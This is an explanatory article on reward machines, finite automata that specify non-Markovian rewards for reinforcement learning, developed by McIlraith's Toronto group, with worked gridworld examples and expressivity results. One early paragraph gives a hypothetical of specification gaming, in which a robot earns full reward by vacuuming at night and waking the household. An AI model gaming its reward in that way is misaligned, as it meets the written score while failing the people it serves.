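# Reward Machines and Temporal-Logic Task Specification at the University of Toronto

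## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and the Toronto research programme

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after every action, and a person normally writes the code that computes it. A reward machine is one way to write that code. It is a small finite automaton (a set of states with labelled arrows between them) that reads events such as "has coffee", records how far a task has progressed, and outputs rewards accordingly. Sheila McIlraith's group at the University of Toronto introduced reward machines in 2018. Its members have since connected them to linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and developed ways for an agent to learn a reward machine from experience.

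### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. This repeats, in some tasks until the agent reaches a terminal state. Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward Machines* as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching s′, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that transition. The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

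"Markov" means that both r and p depend only on the current step. Earlier events matter only if the state records them. A reward that depends on earlier events is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, and much of the Toronto work exists because people often want to use such rewards.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, where the return from step t is

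G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and r₀ is the reward on step t, r₁ the reward on the step after, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps late counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to finish a task quickly.

Many algorithms work through the Q-function. For a policy π, the value q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The Q-function q* of an optimal policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

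q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q*(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that knew q* would have nothing left to learn, since it could pick the highest-value action in every state. But the equation depends on p, which the agent does not know.

Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, gets around this by using real steps as samples. The agent keeps a table of estimates q(s, a). After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

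q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the table holds 0 for the action just taken, the step gave no reward, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the entry rises from 0 to 0.45. Value spreads backwards from the rewarding step to the steps before it, one visit at a time, which is slow when a reward comes only at the end of a long task. The agent must also keep trying actions that look bad, so a common rule is to act at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

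Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means that it can learn about one policy from experience that a different policy produced. The maximum in its update refers to the best next action in the table, whatever the agent actually does next, so it does not matter why the agent took the step. Walking down a corridor to fetch coffee can therefore also improve the agent's estimates for delivering mail, provided there is a way to work out what reward the same walk would have earned under the mail task. The Toronto learning algorithms depend heavily on reusing experience in this way.

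Tables become impractical when there are very many states. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network and train it on random batches of stored past steps. They remain off-policy but are no longer guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient adds a second network that outputs the action directly, for problems such as motor control where actions vary continuously. Guarantees in the reward machine literature usually cover only the table version, so the neural network versions have to be judged by their experimental results.

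### Who writes the reward

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent knows neither the transition probabilities p nor the reward function r. Toro Icarte and his co-authors accept this assumption for p, since a robot does not start out knowing p for the building it will work in. They see much less reason to accept it for r, because artificial agents do not perceive reward in the world as an animal might feel pain. Someone has to program the reward function, even for a robot in a real building. Yet programmers usually give the agent the finished function as a black box. The agent can query it for the reward at the current step but cannot see the stages or conditions that the programmer had in mind.

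*Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McIlraith, 2021) illustrates the point with a robot that must visit four marked places, A, B, C and D, in that order. The reward function is a dozen lines of code. It keeps a counter that goes up by one when the robot reaches the next place on the list, and it returns 1 when the robot reaches D with the counter at three. Anyone who reads the code can see that the task has four stages, but the agent receives only a long run of zeros and, with luck, an occasional 1. Reaching D is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not, and the agent cannot tell why from the robot's position because the counter is hidden from it.

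The group's founding idea is to show the agent the reward function's code, since a person has already written it, and let the agent use its structure. The group chose reward machines as the form for this code. A reward machine for bringing coffee to an office divides the task into two stages, getting the coffee and then delivering it, and the agent can learn about each separately.

This seems right, but it assumes that the reward function has readable structure to show the agent. Toro Icarte and colleagues limit the claim to "most" applications, those in which users program the reward. When developers train a language model on human ratings, the reward typically comes from another neural network, which has millions of weights and no readable stages. Another drawback is that the structure refers to events like "has coffee", which something must detect reliably in the agent's environment. The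 counter program needs such detectors too, but they stay inside the programmer's code, whereas an agent with a reward machine plans its learning around them.

In her talk, McIlraith names two difficulties with reinforcement learning. The first is sample efficiency, since agents may need billions of interactions to learn a good policy. The second is reward specification, the difficulty of writing a reward function for a complicated task. She illustrates the second with requirements for a household robot that are easy to state in English but awkward to express as a number at each step. The robot should run the dishwasher when it is full or when the dishes are needed for the next meal. It should check that bath water is between 38 and 43 degrees Celsius immediately before letting anyone in, and it should not vacuum while somebody is asleep.

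Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward as written and what its designer wanted. For example, a reward for clean floors is misspecified if the designer also wanted the robot to let the household sleep. Specification gaming, which many writers call reward hacking, is scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what the designer wanted. The robot would be doing this if it earned the full reward by vacuuming at three in the morning and waking the household.

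Showing the agent the reward function's code helps directly with sample efficiency but does not by itself address misspecification, since an agent shown a faulty reward function will learn the faulty task sooner. Reward machines can help with misspecification only if a formal language makes it easier for people to write down what they mean, or to notice that they have not. Most of the experimental evidence in the early papers concerns learning speed and policy quality, both measured against the reward as written. McIlraith's group addresses misspecification more directly in a separate line of papers on side effects, the harm an agent does to things its reward leaves out.

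### From temporal logic in planning to reward machines

The idea of rewarding a course of behaviour is much older than the Toronto programme. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) objected that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate for rewards, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. Adding enough history to the state can always make the reward Markov, but they pointed out that doing this by hand is often difficult. They instead had the designer attach values to temporal-logic formulas, from which their algorithm built an equivalent MDP with a Markov reward that standard methods could solve. The three were then at the University of Waterloo, the University of British Columbia and the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, not at Toronto. They continued the work in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*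 (1997).

Reward machines keep the central idea of the 1996 paper, which is to enlarge the state until the reward becomes Markov. Bacchus and his co-authors were working on decision-theoretic planning, where the program computes a policy from a model of how actions change the world. A reinforcement learning agent has no such model and must learn everything from experience, so the Toronto papers emphasize other ways the extra structure can help a learner.

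McIlraith also came to the problem from planning. Her field is knowledge representation, the study of how to write down what a program knows in a form it can reason with. She took her doctorate at Toronto in 1997, spent six years as a research scientist at Stanford, and joined the Toronto faculty in 2003. Her publications show a steady interest in temporally extended goals, which constrain the whole course of a plan and not only its final state. She published on them with Jorge Baier in 2006, and in 2007 she, Baier and Bacchus published a search method for planning with temporally extended preferences. Her work with Bacchus gives her a personal link to the 1996 paper as well as an intellectual one.

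In 2017 the group began to use such formulas to define rewards. Alberto Camacho, one of McIlraith's doctoral students, worked with Chen, Sanner and McIlraith on history-dependent rewards in LTL, adding intermediate rewards to guide a planner's search. In 2018 Rodrigo Toro Icarte, another of McIlraith's doctoral students, wrote a paper with Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and McIlraith on using LTL to teach several tasks to one reinforcement learning agent. Outside the group, Littman and colleagues had proposed temporal logic for specifying tasks in 2017, and Hasanbeig and colleagues followed in 2018.

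Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the earlier work generated a reward function from a specification language. A reward machine gives structure to the reward function itself, which lets a designer reward behaviour to different degrees and not only for success. The paper also introduced Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which uses off-policy updates to learn a sub-policy for each part of the machine simultaneously. Tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy, whereas hierarchical methods, which learn separate skills and then choose among them, can settle on a worse one. The paper demonstrated this in two discrete domains. In a third, continuous domain, a neural-network version of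 QRM found better policies faster than the hierarchical methods did.

### The programme since 2018

The basic scheme requires someone to design the machine, the event detectors to be correct, and the agent to act alone. Much of the group's later work can be read as an attempt to drop one of these requirements.

In 2019, Camacho, Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith proposed that people write tasks in LTL or another formal language and use software to translate them into reward machines. Later that year, Toro Icarte and five co-authors had the agent learn the reward machine from experience, without a human designer, in environments it could only partly observe. In 2021, Pashootan Vaezipoor, Andrew Li, Toro Icarte and McIlraith presented LTL2Action, which trains a single agent to follow LTL instructions it has not met before.

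The 2020 paper, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2022, gives the fullest statement of the basic method. Toro Icarte and colleagues tidied the definition of a reward machine and built on QRM to propose two learning methods, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) and hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). They also released code compatible with the then-standard OpenAI Gym interface. The paper won the 2023 IJCAI-JAIR prize for an outstanding paper from the journal's previous five years.

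Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) next examined event detectors in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Their example is a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from fool's gold, and so cannot be sure which stage of its task it has reached. By then the original team had partly dispersed. Toro Icarte was at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, and Vaezipoor was at both the company Georgian.io and Toronto's Vector Institute, while Li and Klassen remained at the University of Toronto with McIlraith. Valenzano had already moved to Ryerson University, also in Toronto.

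In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained the detectors from a small set of labelled examples instead of writing them by hand. They note that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages had relied on detectors built by hand from the simulator, which matters when interpreting the earlier results. Also in 2025, Varricchione, Klassen and four co-authors in Toronto and the Netherlands added a stack, a simple form of unbounded memory, to the automaton in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*.

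The work continued in two directions in 2026. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), written for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August, applied reward machines to settings where several agents partly cooperate and partly compete. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), presented in Montréal in June, used LTL without rewards to check whether systems built on language models follow rules of behaviour and to intervene when a violation looks likely.

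## How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte and colleagues explained reward machines in 2018 using the office gridworld, a small simulated building in which other groups still run experiments. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. At each step the agent observes its position and moves up, down, left or right. The move always succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is.

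Some cells are special. The agent picks up coffee at either of two coffee stations, picks up mail at the mail room, and delivers what it is carrying when it reaches the office. Several cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them, and four cells bear the letters A, B, C and D. This gives eight propositions:

P = {coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C, D}

Each proposition is true while the agent stands on a cell of the kind it names. For example, "coffee" becomes true when the agent reaches a coffee station and false when it leaves with the cup. The environment state is only the agent's position, so it does not record whether the agent is carrying coffee.

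A labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^P takes one step in the grid, (s, a, s′), and returns the set of propositions that are true on that step, which is called its label. Here 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. For example, L((4,6), left, (3,6)) = {coffee}, because there is a coffee station at (3,6). On most steps the label is the empty set { }. The 2018 version of L took only the new state as input. In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues added the previous state and the action, so that a label could describe a change, such as a movement. The definition assumes that the labels are correct.

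### The definition, and a machine for fetching coffee

The simplest kind of reward machine outputs a number at each step. In their 2022 journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. It is empty if the task never ends.
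- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and a label, and gives the next machine state.
- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

Their main example is bringing coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. The machine needs two states in U: u₀, before the agent has coffee, and u₁, while it is carrying coffee. The terminal state is t after a delivery and b after a breakage. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

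| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | ¬coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | b | 0 |
| u₁ | office ∧ ¬decoration | t | 1 |
| u₁ | ¬office ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | b | 0 |

Each row is an arrow, or edge, in the usual diagram of the machine. Eight propositions allow 256 labels, so δᵤ needs 512 entries for the two states. The conditions are a shorthand that covers all of these entries with six formulas. In each state, exactly one condition fits any given label, so the current state and the label determine where the machine goes next.

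Small differences in these formulas can change which behavior earns the reward. In the 2018 drawing of this machine, the condition for delivery was just "office", so an agent that delivered the coffee and broke a decoration on the same step would have earned the reward. This can't happen on the original map, where the office cell holds no decoration, but the formula would be wrong for a building with a vase in the office doorway.

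The table contains no information about cells or walls, so the agent still has to find out by trial and error where the coffee is and how to get from there to the office. The same table would work in a different building if a labelling function there could detect the same three events.

### A successful episode and a failed one

Parac and colleagues give a short successful episode, which starts at (4,6) with the office two cells below. Running the machine above on it gives:

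| Step | Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to (3,6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right, to (4,6) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down, to (4,5) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down, to (4,4) | {office} | u₁ → t | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the start is about 0.73. Now suppose that the agent goes up instead of down on the third step and lands on a decoration:

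| Step | Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to (3,6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right, to (4,6) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | up, onto a decoration | {decoration} | u₁ → b | 0 |

The episode is over and the return is 0. An agent that broke nothing but never found the coffee would also get 0. So this machine makes breaking a decoration no worse than doing nothing, and the agent's only reason to avoid decorations is that breaking one ends its chance of earning the reward of 1. A designer who thought a broken decoration was worse than no coffee would have to put a negative reward on the two edges that lead to b.

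The machine also gives the same reward for a short delivery as for a long one, so only the discount factor favors speed. In her 2021 talk, McIlraith compares two routes from the same starting point. The nearer coffee station is 7 steps from the start and 18 from the office, while the farther one is 10 steps from the start and 3 from the office. Both routes earn a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the 13-step route is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and the 25-step route is worth 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08. With γ = 1, they would be worth the same.

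### From a history-dependent reward to a Markov one

Suppose the agent starts at (4,6) again but goes down twice without fetching coffee. Its second move takes it from (4,5) to (4,4), just like the last move of the successful episode, and the label is again {office}. But the machine is now in u₀, so the reward is 0 instead of 1. A Markov reward function r(s, a, s′) must assign a single number to the step ((4,5), down, (4,4)), so no such function can express this task.

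Camacho and colleagues make the dependence on history explicit by treating the machine as a function from whole histories to rewards. The function starts in u₀, applies δᵤ to the label of each past step in turn, and uses the resulting machine state to compute the reward for the latest step. Two histories that lead to the same machine state earn the same rewards for the same later steps, so the agent needs to store only the machine state, not the history.

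This is the idea behind the product MDP, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Actions and the discount factor stay the same. While u is not terminal, the transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Once the machine reaches a terminal state it stays there, and all further rewards are 0.

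The environment is the only source of randomness, because the step (s, a, s′) determines the label, and the label and u determine u′ and the reward. The next pair therefore depends only on the current pair and the action, and the reward is Markov over pairs. It follows, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note in their first observation, that any policy over pairs achieves the same expected discounted return in the product MDP as in the original environment with the machine running alongside. An algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP will therefore find one here too. The only change to Q-learning is that its table has entries q(s, u, a) instead of q(s, a).

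In the office, the troublesome step becomes two different steps. Moving down from ⟨(4,5), u₀⟩ leads to ⟨(4,4), u₀⟩ with reward 0, and moving down from ⟨(4,5), u₁⟩ leads to ⟨(4,4), t⟩ with reward 1. The agent also needs the machine state to choose its actions. In the successful episode it visits (4,6) twice and has to go left the first time and down the second, but a policy based only on position would have to treat both visits alike.

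Tracking the machine's state makes the learning problem larger. The grid has 108 cells, so the agent has to choose an action in up to 216 pairs of cell and machine state, and plain Q-learning has to learn about each cell once without coffee and once with it.

The group's released code builds the product MDP in *rm_environment.py*. After every action, the program reads the current events from the environment, updates the machine state and adds it to the agent's observation as a row of zeros with a single 1. The agent receives only the machine's reward, and the program discards the environment's own reward. Anyone who adds a reward machine to an existing environment therefore has to carry over any penalties from the old reward.

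### Machines that output reward functions

A simple reward machine cannot represent a reward that depends on fine details of a step, because it can output at most one number for each combination of machine state and label, and there are finitely many combinations. One task in the 2022 paper uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot receives a reward of 1000 for each lap between two points and, at every step, a small penalty that grows with the square of the forces it applies. Those forces vary continuously, so the penalty can take infinitely many values.

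For such tasks Toro Icarte and colleagues define a general reward machine, in which δᵣ takes only the machine state and returns a whole reward function:

δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ]

When the machine is in state u, the agent's reward is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), so it can depend on anything about the step, including the forces. A general machine with a single state is an ordinary Markov reward function.

Any simple machine can be rewritten in this general form once the labelling function is known. The new reward function for state u looks up the step's label and returns the simple machine's reward for that label, δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In the coffee task, the function for u₀ always returns 0. The function for u₁ returns 1 if the label contains "office" and not "decoration", and 0 otherwise. The general form is somewhat less portable because its reward functions refer to the states and actions of one environment.

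Automata theory has names for these two arrangements. The output of a Mealy machine depends on its current state and its input, and the output of a Moore machine depends on its state alone. Apart from their terminal states, simple reward machines are Mealy machines that output numbers, and general reward machines are Moore machines that output functions. The group did not start with this arrangement, and definitions still vary between papers:

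| Definition | The reward output depends on | Output | Terminal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 | current and next machine state | function | none |
| Camacho and colleagues, 2019 | current machine state and label | function | none |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022, general | current machine state | function | any number |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022, simple | current machine state and label | number | any number |
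| Parac and colleagues, 2026 | current and next machine state | number | one accepting, one rejecting |

The main reason for the change in 2022 was to reduce the number of reward functions. When the output is a function of (s, a, s′), the label can be computed within that function, so each edge doesn't need its own. The coffee machine has six edges but needs only two reward functions, one for u₀ and one for u₁. Simple reward machines kept the Mealy form because they output plain numbers, which can't depend on the label, so a Moore version may need extra states to produce the right reward.

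Terminal states also made the diagrams smaller. The 2018 coffee machine had four ordinary states, two of which were dead ends where the agent could earn no more reward. In 2018, a "simple" machine had one fixed reward for each pair of current and next states, so two labels that led from u to the same u′ had to earn the same amount. The 2022 definition lets them earn different amounts.

### A loop and a free order

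The patrol task, visiting A, B, C and D in that order, needs four machine states and no terminal state:

| Machine state | Label that advances the machine | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | B | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | C | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ | D | u₀ | 1 |

On any other label, the machine stays in its current state and outputs 0. The four states match the four values of the counter in McIlraith's program for the same task. The last edge leads back to u₀, so the agent can repeat the loop until the episode ends, earning a reward of 1 per lap.

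Suppose the agent visits D, A, C, B, C and D. The first D does nothing, because the machine is waiting for A. After A the machine is in u₁, where it waits for B, so the first C does nothing either. Then B, C and D complete the lap, and the final D earns the 1. This machine therefore allows detours, such as passing through C on the way from A to B. A strict patrol would need a different machine, in which visiting the wrong letter leads to failure. The English phrase "in that order" can mean either, so the person who draws the machine has to decide. Toro Icarte and colleagues used both kinds of ordering in another test domain, where the agent has to touch coloured balls in sequence and some of the tasks end in failure if it touches a ball of the wrong colour.

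In other tasks the order does not matter. When the agent must deliver both coffee and mail, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ if the agent gets coffee first or to u₂ if it gets mail first. Getting the other item moves the machine to u₃, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The agent can then learn to fetch the closer item first. If the machine required coffee first, an agent that passed the mail room on its way to the coffee would have to come back later.

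In the 2018 drawing of this machine, one edge leaves u₀ for "coffee" and another for "mail", so it is unclear which to take if both are true on the same step. That cannot happen on the office map, where coffee and mail are in different cells. On a map where it could, the machine would need another edge from u₀ to u₃ for when both are true, and the existing edges would need the conditions "coffee and not mail" and "mail and not coffee".

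Allowing items to be collected in any order also takes more states. The machine has to distinguish every possible set of items collected so far, so n items need 2ⁿ states before the delivery, compared with n + 1 for a fixed order. Coffee and mail need four states instead of three. Ten items would need 11 states in a fixed order but 1,024 in any order, which is too many to draw by hand.

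## Tasks that ordinary rewards cannot express, and what reward machines add

Tasks like fetching coffee, whose reward depends on the past, are relevant to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers have since proved that this fails for many tasks if the reward has to be Markov. A reward machine adds memory of the past, which repairs some of these failures but not others.

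### Three definitions of a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent using only rewards. They let Alice define the task in one of three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. Each of these must earn more than every policy outside the set.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might rank some policies as excellent, some as good and some as dangerous, and have no opinion about the rest.
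- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want the agent to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a subgoal within 20.

A reward function expresses the task if the discounted returns from the start state agree with Alice's set or ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that, under each definition, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward expresses the task.

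Their main counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. In a two-step version, the agent acts on the left, moves to the right whatever it did, and acts again. Alice wants it to use each action exactly once. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. With a Markov reward r, the four possible policies earn:

| Policy | Acceptable | Return |
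|---|---|---|
| π₁₂ | yes | r(left, 1) + γ · r(right, 2) |
| π₂₁ | yes | r(left, 2) + γ · r(right, 1) |
| π₁₁ | no | r(left, 1) + γ · r(right, 1) |
| π₂₂ | no | r(left, 2) + γ · r(right, 2) |

The two acceptable returns contain the same four terms as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have a higher total, so no choice of r works. This happens because the right action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. A more natural task with the same problem is to pick any direction in a grid and keep moving that way.

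Abel and colleagues also describe a less worrying counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies always yield the same reward, so no reward function can make one better than the other.

For each definition, they give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then computes each policy's discounted number of visits to each state. A policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visit counts, so Alice's requirements become linear equations and inequalities. A linear program finds the rewards that maximize the gap between the acceptable policies and the fringe. If the largest gap is zero, the task has no Markov reward.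 Checking the fringe is enough because any series of one-state improvements from a worse policy to an acceptable one must pass through it.

The algorithms run in polynomial time, but they need the environment's transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent normally does not have. Knowing the environment also matters for the designer, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

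Inexpressible tasks do not seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them. The share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so this experiment does not show how often real tasks are inexpressible.

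### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three classes of task that designers often care about. It defines a task as a ranking of all policies, because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy and the reward therefore has to rank imperfect ones correctly too. Finding a reward that only makes one chosen policy optimal would be trivial, since every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward.

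In multi-objective tasks, the designer has several reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ, perhaps for speed, safety and energy use, and a rule for trading off their expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ also does. This excludes many sensible rules, such as ranking policies by their worst objective, giving safety strict priority over speed, or maximizing speed once safety reaches a threshold. A Markov reward can express these rules only in degenerate cases, such as when the same objective is always the worst.

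Risk-sensitive tasks cause a different problem. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing, worth 5.5 on average, to a guaranteed 5. A cautious designer might prefer the guaranteed 5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total reward. The guaranteed option is then worth √5 (about 2.24) and the gamble ½√11 (about 1.66).

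Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express this kind of caution. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns must satisfy G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b > 0. This rescaling leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In an environment where the agent never returns to an earlier state, a designer who knows the layout can sometimes write a suitable reward, but it may fail in other environments.

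Modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. In this example, the agent never has to return, as long as it still can. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express any such task in a single known environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the modal condition makes no real difference. To write the reward for one environment, the designer would have to work out which states allow the agent to return to the start.

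### The argument for a richer state

Adding the relevant events to the state, as the product MDP does, resolves the counterexamples that involve the past, because the reward then becomes Markov.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make this precise. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories, and start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

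- Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, and the designer prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for a transition t after a history h as the change in utility:

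r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards over an episode is the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis to hold if the reward can depend on everything that has happened.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same transition t comes before either of two possible futures. The designer's preference between the futures must then be γ(t) times as strong as it would be without t, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r with

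u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The task of using each action once violates the fifth axiom. If Alice took action 1 on the left, she prefers action 2 on the right, but if she took action 2 on the left, she prefers action 1 on the right. Multiplying by γ(t) can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it.

The axioms are open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who thinks that justice and mercy have no common measure would reject the completeness axiom. A reward machine does not help, since it also outputs a single number at each step.

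The argument for a richer state is correct, but someone still has to decide what the state should contain. Abel and colleagues take the environment's states as given, and warn that rewards over whole histories are hard to learn because there are so many histories. In the office gridworld, an agent has 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose its next ten moves. The reward machine for the coffee task sorts the resulting histories into four groups, one for each of its states u₀, u₁, t and b. A reward machine is thus a compact way to enrich the state. Bowling and colleagues allow for this, noting that a designer's state could include a finite state machine that defines an otherwise non-Markov reward.

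### Which failures memory repairs

If the designer's preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, some history-dependent reward expresses the task, although that reward may need a lot of memory.

A reward machine can express the task of using each action once. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ after action 1 or to u₂ after action 2. It then gives a reward of 1 for action 2 in u₁ or for action 1 in u₂. For the task of moving in only one direction in a grid, a reward machine needs a starting state, a state for each of the four directions, and a terminal state for an agent that turns. Policies that differ only in cells the agent never visits still receive the same reward, but they also produce the same behaviour.

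Memory also solves the problem in the square-root example. Without discounting, the first unit of reward should count for 1 and the second for √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so the agent needs to remember its running total. A reward machine can store that total if it takes only finitely many values.

Memory is not always enough to express a task that ranks policies by their lowest expected score across several objectives. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between an action that scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety and an action that does the reverse. Each action has a lowest score of 0, while a policy that flips a fair coin has an expected score of ½ on both objectives, so it ranks above both actions. But under any reward function, the coin-flipping policy earns the average of what the two actions earn, which cannot be more than both. Memory doesn't help because the agent has nothing to remember.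 Skalse and Abate explain the failure by the fact that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That is true in longer tasks, but it is only part of the problem. Memory would be enough if the designer wanted the smaller of the two scores to be high in each episode, because that depends only on a single history.

Constraints on expected returns fail for a similar reason. Suppose a designer wants as much speed as possible while keeping the expected safety score at 0 or higher. Option X scores 10 for speed and −1 for safety, Y scores 5 and 0, and Z scores 0 and 1. The designer prefers Y to X because X breaks the constraint. If each is mixed equally with Z, the mixture with X scores 5 for speed and 0 for safety, and the mixture with Y scores 2.5 and 0.5. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the designer now prefers the one with X because it is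 faster. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a reversal of this kind and conclude that such constraints fall outside their definition of a goal. A designer who needs the constraint might conclude instead that the definition is too narrow.

A reward with memory can only partly express a penalty on variance. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add either 0 or 1. If the penalty is large, the best policy is to choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. A reward with memory of the first number can make this policy optimal. But variance depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, not on any one history, so memory does not in general reproduce the penalty's ranking of all policies.

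Modal tasks depend on what an agent can do, which a record of what it has done does not show. Two robots may each have gone through a door, but only one can go back because the other's door locked behind it. A designer could add the proposition "can return to the start" to a reward machine, but this would move the difficulty from the reward to the labelling function, which would need knowledge of the building to work out what is reachable.

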